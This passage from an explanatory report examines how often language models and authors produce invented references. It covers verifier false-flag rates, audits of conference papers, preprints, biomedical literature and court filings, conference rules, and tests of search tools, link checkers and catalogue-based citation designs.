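When invented references are rare, most of a verifier's flags can be wrong even if it seldom flags a sound reference. Xu and colleagues audited papers from eight machine-learning and security conferences with a program that wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand sound references, yet about seven in ten of its flags were false.

The odds are worse for an editor judging a whole paper, because every reference is another chance of a false flag. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 1% of sound references. A sound paper with 40 references then has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of passing without a flag, so the verifier would flag about one sound paper in three. The last column below assumes that 1% of papers contain an invented reference, close to the share Xu and colleagues found, and that the verifier catches all of them.

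| Sound references wrongly flagged | Sound papers with at least one flag | Flagged papers that contain an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 20% |
| 1% | 33% | 3% |
| 5% | 87% | 1% |

Few verifiers have a false-flag rate close to 1%. Even bibtex-updater, one of the more cautious, wrongly flagged 5.1% of clean machine-learning records. The table treats false flags as random, but in practice they cluster in papers that cite many books, websites or works in other languages. A verifier would therefore flag fewer papers than the table shows, but it would keep flagging the same kinds of author.

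The number of flagged references in a paper helps to separate invented references from false alarms. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Their program looked at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and flagged any whose title had no close match in four databases. They then checked by hand all 2,950 papers that had at least one flag, stopping at the first invented reference in each.

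| Flags in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 to 8 | 67 | 49 | 73% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Sakai and colleagues explain that a garbled title or a failed match seldom happens several times in one paper. A conference that checked only papers with four or more flags would read 77 papers instead of 2,950 but find only 59 of the 295 affected papers. Two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags.

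### How many conference papers are affected

Sakai and colleagues confirmed invented references in 20 papers (0.3%) from 2024 and 275 (2.6%) from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures for this group of papers because the search skipped references to most other publications. However, the definition of an invented reference is slightly wider than a work that does not exist, since it includes references that resemble a real paper but have at least two key details, such as the title and authors, that match no reliable source.

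Xu and colleagues found a smaller increase in the share of papers with an invalid reference, from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so some of the earlier cases must have other causes, such as copied errors and untraceable works. If those causes continued at the same rate, they could account for up to half of the 2025 cases.

Two audits of NeurIPS 2025 disagree by a factor of about five. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 faulty references from about 1% of the 4,841 papers they scanned (51 papers in one place, 53 in another). One paper contained 13 of the references, and another cited two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others". The list includes real works cited with false authors or paraphrased titles, errors that Shmatko and colleagues consider typical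 of language models and rare in human writing.

The list is a poor guide to how common the problem is. GPTZero, which sells the checker, says it found hundreds of such references but lists only 100. The company says the checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but in the *CiteAudit* test it caught 72.4% of the faulty references in real manuscripts.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one NeurIPS 2025 paper in twenty contains at least two references that were likely invented. The count includes works that do not exist and real works cited with substantially wrong author lists, but ignores errors in venue or year. The study found a similar share at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, and likely inventions even in award-winning papers.

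That estimate depends heavily on how often their program, RefChecker, wrongly flags a sound reference. If it did so 1% of the time, about 6% of papers with 40 references would have two or more false flags, more than the share they report. At 0.1%, fewer than one paper in a thousand would. RefChecker searches the web for references it cannot find in databases, which should remove many false flags. Russinovich and colleagues also found that the share of flagged papers rose at several conferences after ChatGPT appeared, which a constant rate of false flags would not explain. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, but the figure of one in twenty is less certain than the lower rates from hand-checked audits.

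The problem is also recent in computing education research. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, screened 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. Automated checks and a first round of manual coding left 464 suspicious references, and further manual searches confirmed that 30 were invented. These appeared in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. Thirteen of the references cited works that do not exist, and the other 17 gave a real title with at least some false authors. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected.

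Many of the other suspicious references came from database errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors did not match the record in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In the largest group, 229 references, the printed paper had the correct reference and ACM's data did not. An accented name could cause a mismatch, as when the data split "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

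### Counting the excess

Checking millions of papers by hand is too slow, so in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the total number of invented references without deciding which ones were invented. (Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested models with date limits, are a different group.) The study used 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

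Researchers measured the share of references whose titles matched no record, then subtracted the equivalent share for the years before language models came into wide use. For example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to invention. This cancels out the verifier's ordinary errors, as long as the rate of those errors stays constant.

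A search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing websites and other non-academic sources reduced that to 2.33%, correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. The share still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024.

| Archive | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated inventions that month |
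|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending these trends to December gives 146,932 invented references for 2025. PubMed Central contributes nearly two thirds of the August total, so the annual figure depends mostly on an estimate scaled up from the 10% sample.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models caused the rise. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44, and so did individual papers with more of these signs. The rise was spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. This pattern fits authors accepting a few suggestions without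 checking them better than it fits models writing entire papers.

Anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would also count as invention. For example, databases could be taking longer to index new work, or authors could be citing more material that databases don't cover. The SSRN figure needs particular caution because its reference lists came from Crossref's records, not from the papers themselves. The screening can also miss inventions. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invention that has spread from paper to paper would pass. They consider their totals a lower bound.

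The hand-checked data from Sakai and colleagues allow a rough test of the excess method. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with at least one flag rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. The excess method would attribute all 3.8 points to invention. The share of papers with a confirmed invention rose by 2.3 points, about 60% of that increase. Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true proportion may be higher. The excess method seems to give the right order of magnitude, at least in this field.

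### Two very different rates for biomedicine

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*), an audit that looked for individual cases in biomedical papers, found far fewer. It covered 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and identified 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, with a precision of 91%. In early 2026, one paper in 277 was affected. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many invented references in the same archive for August 2025 alone.

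The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 references each, so 277 papers would have about 10,800. At the 0.27% rate from Zhao and colleagues, about 29 of those would be invented. The *Lancet* audit found only one affected paper among the 277. If that paper had one or two invented references, the two rates differ by a factor of roughly 15 to 29. The gap is smaller when measured by paper, since the share of papers with an unmatched reference rose by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in each of the four archives.

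Part of the gap comes from how each method treats doubtful cases. The excess method counts a reference that nobody can find, while an audit of individual cases leaves it out unless there is enough evidence that the work does not exist. A precision of 91% means that about 3,700 of the 4,046 were really inventions, but precision does not measure how many the audit missed.

The *Lancet* audit may have missed many invented references. Denny and colleagues put the number of references in the audit at more than 125 million, so the 97.1 million may be only those the team could check. If the other 28 million lacked an identifier or a usable record, they could easily include most of the invented references, because a nonexistent work is especially likely to lack both.

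Overcounting by Zhao and colleagues probably explains less of the difference. If invented references made up only 60% of their excess, as in the language-processing papers, the PubMed Central rate would drop from 0.27% to about 0.16%, still at least eight times the *Lancet* rate. That share may be different for biomedical references, though, and nobody has hand-checked a sample of the excess there. For now, the *Lancet* count is best treated as a minimum, and the true rate could be several times higher.

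The hand-checked count is also much lower in computer science. The 2025 results from Xu and colleagues work out to about one invalid reference in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for arXiv as a whole in August 2025. However, the two sets contain different papers, and the conference papers that Xu and colleagues checked had passed peer review.

### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

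Zhao and colleagues compared papers with unmatched references to other papers from the same field and period. Because some unmatched references are ordinary errors, the team gave each one a probability of being invented, based on how far the unmatched rate had risen by that date.

Less experienced researchers were more likely to cite invented references. In many fields, the last author listed on a paper is the senior member of the team. Before 2023, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than those in the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 the two groups were publishing at similar rates. Relative to the comparison group, output from authors who cited invented references had nearly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. Language models may have helped them write more, but the comparison cannot prove it,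 since new researchers often publish more as their careers develop.

Single authors and small teams also had higher rates. A larger team has more people who might notice a strange reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that inexperienced authors are less likely to notice one because they know less of the literature.

The names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's profile. The names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, who had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than authors in a matched set of real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. This fits the memory account, because prominent researchers' names appear far more often in a model's training data, which makes the model more likely to produce them.

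Invented references may account for only a small part of the bias towards prominent authors. In the papers that contained them, the valid references also favoured prominent authors more than valid references in similar papers did. A model probably suggested some of those valid references too. If so, a verifier that removes every invented reference would leave most of the bias in place.

### What moderators, editors and reviewers catch

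arXiv's moderators reject some manuscripts before they appear, with help from automated screening, but they do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that 2.2% of the references in them were inventions by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators evidently reject careless papers for other reasons. But accepted papers contain far more references in total, so an estimated 78.8% of inventions still passed moderation.

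Journals caught an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of those references remained. The survival rate for invented references could be somewhat lower if some of the unmatched ones cited genuine works missing from the databases, since editors would have had no reason to remove those.

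Invented references were clearly less common in the 10% of journals with the highest impact and clearly more common in the lowest 10%. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

A small survey by Xu and colleagues suggests why so many invented references get through. Of the 94 researchers who gave valid responses, 87.2% used AI tools in their work. Among authors, 41.5% admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly. Reviewers have little time to check them, since a typical paper in these fields has about 40 references.

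Invented references that get published can make later screening harder, because Google Scholar creates entries from papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references leading only to such entries had risen steeply since 2024.

### What conferences and arXiv did in 2026

Several conferences began rejecting papers for invented references, but their definitions differ and none of them published a false-positive rate.

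| Venue | Action or rule | What it covers | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Rejection without a decision on merit, with a right of appeal | Works that do not exist, or badly wrong details | "Significant", with no figure |
| ACL | Rejection of more than 100 accepted papers | Works that do not exist | No figure |
| NeurIPS | Violation of the Code of Conduct | "Hallucinated citations", without a detailed definition | No figure |
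| ICML | No specific rule in its peer-review ethics policy | – | – |
| arXiv | Proposed lengthy bans | Fabricated references | No figure |

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has described its procedure in the most detail. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it considered authors to have violated its Code of Ethics if their papers contained hallucinated references. It then ran a program that compared the references in each submission with several databases and the web. According to ICLR (2026), the program would flag, for example, a reference whose foreign-language title the authors had translated into English. The area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, checked the flags first, and then the program chairs checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper.

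This checking was clearly necessary. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If each paper had 40 references and the program had wrongly flagged 1% of sound references, it would have flagged about 6,500 sound papers. ICLR rejected 779 papers for procedural and content violations of all kinds and did not say how many had invented references, so at most 4% of submissions were rejected for that reason. Edward Tian of GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired his company to check future submissions.

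ACL acted much later in the process, after accepting the papers. During final checks for the 2026 conference, it used an automated system to flag references and had experts confirm that the works did not exist. It rejected more than 100 accepted papers, and later decided that their authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process. Sakai and colleagues had found 32 affected papers in the main and Findings volumes of ACL 2025, though with a narrower search.

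Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference should not lead to immediate punishment, because the author may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would prefer conferences to agree first on preventive measures, such as tools for checking a paper before submission. ACL's chairs, by contrast, hold authors responsible for confirming that every source exists, regardless of who or what wrote the reference.

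NeurIPS (2026) also makes authors responsible for every reference, and lets them use any tool to write the paper. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* has no rule on invented references, though its ban on fraud and knowingly inaccurate statements might cover some cases. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken the rules on using language models to write reviews, but these rejections had nothing to do with references (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

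arXiv's proposed bans, which Denny and colleagues mention, would affect an author's future work as well as the paper in question. A false positive would then cost much more than a rejected submission, and so would a definition that treated a corrupted reference as an invented one. In the computing-education study, 17 of the 30 confirmed references had the title of a real paper. ICLR's definition could cover many of those, while a strict reading of ACL's would not.

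### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have also filed documents that cite court decisions that do not exist. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm, had attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

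Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the main public database of court decisions that found or suggested that someone had relied on false material from an AI system. By late 2025 it held several hundred decisions from many countries. Most involve invented cases, but some involve false quotations or misrepresented real decisions, so the total includes more than invented references.

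The total can't be converted into an error rate, because the database leaves out filings that contain no invented citations. It also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before the judge wrote about them. The number of entries can rise because more people are filing invented cases or because judges have become more alert to them. Detection may be better in court than in peer review, since opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited against them, but nobody has audited ordinary court filings the way scientific papers have been audited.

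## Whether search stops models inventing references

Screening a paper or a court filing can only catch a false reference after someone has used it. A search tool might prevent the error, because the model can look up a paper's details instead of generating them from its training. Most commercial assistants can now search, but they still produce some false references.

A model that can search may still write a reference from memory, either without searching or without using the results. It may also find the right paper but copy its details incorrectly. Search results are added to the text the model reads before it writes, which makes the correct names and numbers much more likely. But the model still produces the reference one token at a time, and its training still influences each token, so errors can occur. If the results show only a title and a first author, the model must either leave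 out the volume and pages or fill them in from memory.

### Finding a paper the user has named

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with their makers' own search tools switched on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry. Because every paper was real, the test measures corrupted references and gives little evidence of how often a model with search makes up a whole work.

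The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. Most of the errors were omissions, usually of an issue number or a DOI, which accounted for 10.1% of fields. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.0% came from a different paper and 1.8% were invented. The figure for invented fields is probably too high. When asked for a paper on a type of kidney cancer surgery, GPT-5 returned a different paper by the same first author from the same year. The scoring labelled the title, journal and DOI as coming from another paper, but it labelled the volume, issue and pages as invented, although they matched that other paper too.

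The scoring counted small differences in title formatting as errors, which lowers the 50.9% share of wholly correct entries. It also counted the author field as correct if the first surname matched, which raises the share because the prompt had already supplied that name. Requiring every surname would cut author accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%. Even after allowing for differences in how names are written, this could reduce the share of wholly correct entries to about 43%.

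Accuracy depended heavily on the paper. Each cell in the table gives the share of fields that were right, followed by the share of entries that were right in every field.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7% / 60.3% | 93.4% / 68.2% | 93.1% / 64.1% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% / 42.7% | 77.8% / 49.0% | 86.8% / 49.6% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9% / 23.0% | 54.7% / 28.8% | 83.4% / 39.3% |

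Across the three models, field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, so failing to search explains little of the gap. Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs the record from memory. In one example, Gemini got the authors, title, year and venue of a well-known 2012 paper right but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range is the right length but starts nine pages too early. Gemini may have reproduced the range imperfectly from memory, or it may have copied it from a web page that numbers the volume differently. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the companies' search tools do not show which happened.

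Another possible cause of the gap, and a simpler one, is that search itself works better for famous papers. A famous paper's full record is on many web pages, while a paper from last month may be in few databases and have no page numbers yet. In support of this, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for AI papers published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, before any of them appeared, so memory cannot explain the drop.

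GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the highly cited papers. It wrote 49 entries without searching, nearly all for highly cited papers, and got 85.1% of their fields right, which is better than it did on little-cited papers with search. Memory clearly helps with highly cited papers, but the study did not run the same prompts with search switched off, so it could not measure how much.

### Links that lead nowhere

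Assistants with search often cite a web address instead of a full reference. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links in ten 2025 systems' answers to 100 research questions. Two systems were *deep research agents*, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

A dead link can be invented, or it can be the address of a real page that has since disappeared. To tell them apart, the team looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed the link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy from any date.

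| System | Links | Dead, but archived | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 0% | 7.4% |
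| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch call the last column a lower bound, but gaps in the archive inflate its figures. Many real pages were never archived, and when one of those goes offline, the test counts its link as invented. The test also treats a failed connection as a dead link. When the team reopened a sample of links in an ordinary browser, about half of those that had failed to connect led to working sites.

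The method can also miss inventions. Some sites return a normal page for any address, so an invented link to one of them looks live. The team also never counted a link as dead if the server refused automated visitors, as many journal publishers' servers do. In a second set of links, servers refused between 7% and 17% of requests, depending on the model. The team reports that 99.7% of a sample of these refused links were not dead, but most of the sample only led to another block or paywall when opened in a browser. A block or paywall shows that the publisher's site was running but doesn't show that the article existed, so invented links to journal articles could easily be among them. These errors don't obviously cancel out, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

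The zeros in the table are odd because four OpenAI models produced about 109 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suggest that these models wrote addresses that did not come from their search results. A technical fault could also produce the zeros. If the program that extracted the links left a stray character or a tracking tag at the end of each address, every archive lookup might fail.

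OpenAI's research agent averaged 41 links per question, of which one or two were probably invented, while Google's averaged 113, of which about 15 probably were. Across the two agents, 10.7% of links were probably invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems, but Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. Its rate was almost three times that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than all four of OpenAI's simpler systems. Searching in more steps therefore does not necessarily produce more invented links. The two agents probably differ because of how they turn the pages they have read into citations, but neither company has published enough detail to check this.

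A model that copies its search results perfectly will still cite some dead links. The team took the second set of 168,021 links, for questions written by experts, from the search tools' records instead of the models' answers. Between 4.2% and 9.4% were dead, depending on the model. Since the search tools had supplied these links, most of the dead ones probably led to pages that had moved or closed. The rate varied from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology, which may reflect how long websites last in each field more than anything the models did.

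### Comparing search with no search

The best test of search would give a model the same requests with search on and off, and change nothing else. Xu and colleagues came closest with their thirteen models. The average share of invalid references was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it. With search, the share rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 75.8% to 68.1% for ERNIE 4.5.

These results are weak evidence that search does not help. Nine of the thirteen rates changed by less than one percentage point, which is hard to explain if the models were reading search results. The third-party service that Xu and colleagues used may not have given the models each developer's full search tools. The runs with search also used step-by-step reasoning, so even GPT-5's large increase could have come from the reasoning.

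Other studies test products as people use them. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested the model with 70 questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, asking each one five times in February and March 2026. They classed 195 of the 2,736 references (7.1%) as fabricated, including any real works that PubMed does not index. Only 49.3% were correct in every bibliographic field. ChatGPT could answer with or without searching, but the researchers did not record when it searched and had no comparison without search. An earlier study found a similar rate, 7.9%, for GPT-4o mini, but used different questions and settings.

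Some of the errors suggest that ChatGPT was writing from memory. Some PubMed numbers were wrong by a single digit, and some titles blended two similar papers, which would be unlikely if the program were copying a record. The errors were also concentrated in certain answers. If each of the roughly eight references in an answer had an independent, even chance of being correct, only around 1% of answers would have been free of errors, but 8% were. ChatGPT may have searched for only some of the answers, although some topics were also harder than others.

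*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared free chatbots' answers, collected in April 2025, to ten questions from parents of children having surgery for hypospadias, a common birth defect. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical assistant, were real. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references, and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33.

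These shares make the general chatbots look more reliable than they were, because many of their references only mentioned a guideline without identifying a document. Among references to a specific work, DeepSeek invented 13 of 19 and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but only 5 of its 40 references were specific enough to check. OpenEvidence's result is encouraging, but finding no inventions in a sample of only 47 references is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The products also differ in much more than search. Reviewers flagged more severe safety problems in OpenEvidence's advice than in any other chatbot's.

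Access to a search engine apparently doesn't stop a chatbot from inventing references on its own. Aljamaan and colleagues (2024), whose study Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch summarise, scored medical chatbots on a scale where 11 was the worst. Bing's chatbot scored 11, the same as ChatGPT 3.5, while Elicit, a research tool that retrieves papers, scored 1.

The largest reported benefit comes from OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, described in *Nature* in February 2026. It finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and writes a cited answer from them, according to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (2026). The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that GPT-4o invented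 78% to 90% of its research citations. The developers found no invented references in OpenScholar's reviews of computer science or biomedicine, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

One version of OpenScholar uses GPT-4o as its writer, so this comes close to comparing one model with and without retrieval. The gap is so wide partly because the questions called for recent literature, which models recall badly. OpenScholar also draws on a fixed collection of papers, so every passage it works from comes from a real paper. The result shows what retrieval can achieve in a system built around it, but an ordinary chatbot that can browse the web may do much worse.

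Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval gave answers that were wrong or misused a real source 17% to 33% of the time. Naboulsi's introduction lists this range alongside rates of invented references, but the range doesn't measure how often the tools invented cases.

None of these studies tested the leading assistants of late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from *BizSage* (September 2026), in which the developers of a business-research system compared it with other research agents. They extracted every citation from twenty literature surveys per system, looked each up in Crossref and checked the unmatched ones by hand. They found no invented references among BizSage's 894 citations, five among InternAgent-1.5's and two among EvoScientist's. These results suggest that agents can now keep invented references rare, at least in the developers'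 own test. But about 40% of InternAgent's real citations were to papers from unrelated fields.

### Letting a model check its links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch also built urlhealth, a link checker that a model can use while it works. The program requests a URL and returns one of four results: the page is live, dead but archived, dead and never archived, or of unclear status. A model that receives a warning can look for another source, replace the link and check again.

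They gave the checker to three models and had them answer 435 of the expert questions.

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6 times |

The checker very probably helps, but the reductions in dead links may be exaggerated. The links in the "before" column seem to come from the search tools' records, while the models proposed those in the "after" column as citations. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in its earlier run over the full set of questions, compared with 11 when it used the checker. A model that simply cited the best few of its search results would probably have had fewer dead links even without a checker.

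The paper gives a second set of results that does not match the first. It classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented and another 0.6% as dead but archived, or 2.4% in total. The two sets may cover different links. For example, one may include every link the model proposed and the other only those it kept. If the 2.4% applies to the final answers, the reduction for GPT-5.1 is about sevenfold.

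The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or had paywalls. In a sample of such links from the earlier run, 11% were dead. If the same rate held here, roughly another 1% to 2% of all links would be dead. The checker also never reads the page, so it would pass a link to an unrelated article.

A model must also act on the warnings. In a preliminary test, GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the checker repeatedly but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of the links in its answers were still dead, including 48 that were probably invented. The software could have removed those links itself.

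### Replacing retyped details with a fetched record

For full references, Rao and Callison-Burch built a program called clibib. It takes a DOI, another identifier or a title and fetches the matching record from databases such as Crossref, DBLP and PubMed. No language model writes any part of that record. They tried it in two ways.

In the one-stage version, the model had web search and clibib as tools and had to find the paper, call clibib and write the entry in one process. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote its entry using web search alone. Software then fetched the database record and gave the model both the record and the entry, with instructions to use the record's values if the titles matched and otherwise keep its own entry. The table shows the share of correct fields.

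| Method | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| clibib as a tool, one stage | 86.7% | 84.0% | – |
| Separate revision, two stages | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

The two-stage version raised the share of fully correct entries across the three models from 50.9% to 78.3%. It also introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the one-stage version. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the simpler task, since a model that only has to compare two entries cannot get distracted by searching.

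That may be true, but the two versions also differed in how they identified each paper. The published algorithm for the two-stage version looks up each paper by the web address, DOI or title stored in the benchmark, so it starts with details of the correct paper, often including its exact identifier. In the one-stage version, the model had to find an identifier by searching, and could pick the wrong paper. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. When it had copied a field from a different paper, the one-stage version corrected the mistake 15% of the time and the two-stage version 57%. A test of whether the separation itself helps would have to start both versions from the same identifier.

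A smaller problem is that Rao and Callison-Burch built much of the answer key with clibib, so an entry copied from clibib is likely to match the key even if the database is wrong. They compared the key with DBLP or PubMed in three of the four fields and found that the gains were larger there. This is reassuring, but DBLP contained only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers they looked up, so much of the key had no independent check.

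Some failures remain even when the fetched record is right. Claude often failed to fill in missing fields that the database could have supplied, although the prompt told it to use the database's values. A program that printed the record directly would not have this problem.

### Citing only what the system has retrieved

The strictest design does not let the model write references at all:

1. The software searches a catalogue and gives the model a list of records, each with an identifier.
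2. The model writes its text and marks each citation with an identifier from the list.
3. The software rejects any identifier that is not on the list.
4. For each accepted identifier, the software prints the reference directly from the catalogue.

The model can still generate a request for a nonexistent work, but step 3 keeps that work out of the answer. Step 4 prevents the model from changing an author or a page number. The same rule can work for links if the software accepts only addresses of pages the system has opened. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suggest that OpenAI's research agent may do something like this, which would explain its lower rate of invented links, but they could not confirm it.

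Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) tests a version of this design using DBLP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce BibTeX entries for 104 real papers from deliberately vague descriptions, with changes such as paraphrased titles and missing authors. Szeider ran the experiment three times. With ordinary web search, 28.2% of the entries were perfect. When the model chose a record and the software exported it, 82.7% were perfect and none had corrupted details.

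The comparison with web search changes both the source and how the entry is written. It also favours a tool that searches DBLP, because every target paper was in DBLP. A third version separates the two effects by giving the model access to DBLP but letting it write the entry itself. Rao and Callison-Burch report that this version also corrupted no details, but left out the DOI, volume and pages in 36.5% of cases. Access to a reliable database therefore removed the false details, and exporting the entry directly also prevented these omissions.

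A system with the strict design can cite only what its catalogue contains. When models used clibib to look up AI papers, 18.2% of the lookups found no record, largely because many workshop papers and preprints are missing from the databases. Someone using a strict system would have to add such works by hand or leave them out. Similarly, Bernstein and colleagues describe a medical system that drew only on a curated collection. It hallucinated much less but declined to answer more often.

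The catalogue must also be reliable. Google Scholar has entries for works that nobody can find, and a system that accepted them would cite invented references. Web pages pose a similar risk. A real article may have an invented reference in its bibliography, and a model may copy it even after searching and reading the page correctly. Looking up the copied reference in a reliable catalogue before citing it would stop most of these errors.

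## Real sources that do not support the claim

A system that cites only records from a reliable catalogue should rarely cite a work that does not exist, but it can still cite a real work for a claim it does not make. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a court filing that cited a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, and quoted it as holding that "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The opinion does not contain that sentence. Looking up the case would confirm that it exists, but only someone who read the opinion would notice the error.

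Verma expects such errors to matter more as invented cases become easier to catch. Retrieval is often said to shift the problem from whether a source exists to whether it supports the claim. That could mean that search makes models misuse real sources more often, or only that misused sources make up most of the remaining errors once invented ones become rare.

### Scoring a paragraph

Researchers use two measures of support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence that cites it. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources taken together. A checker's precision and recall instead measure how well it finds faults.

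Take a hypothetical paragraph about a bridge, with four sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cited | Contents of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A | The opening year |
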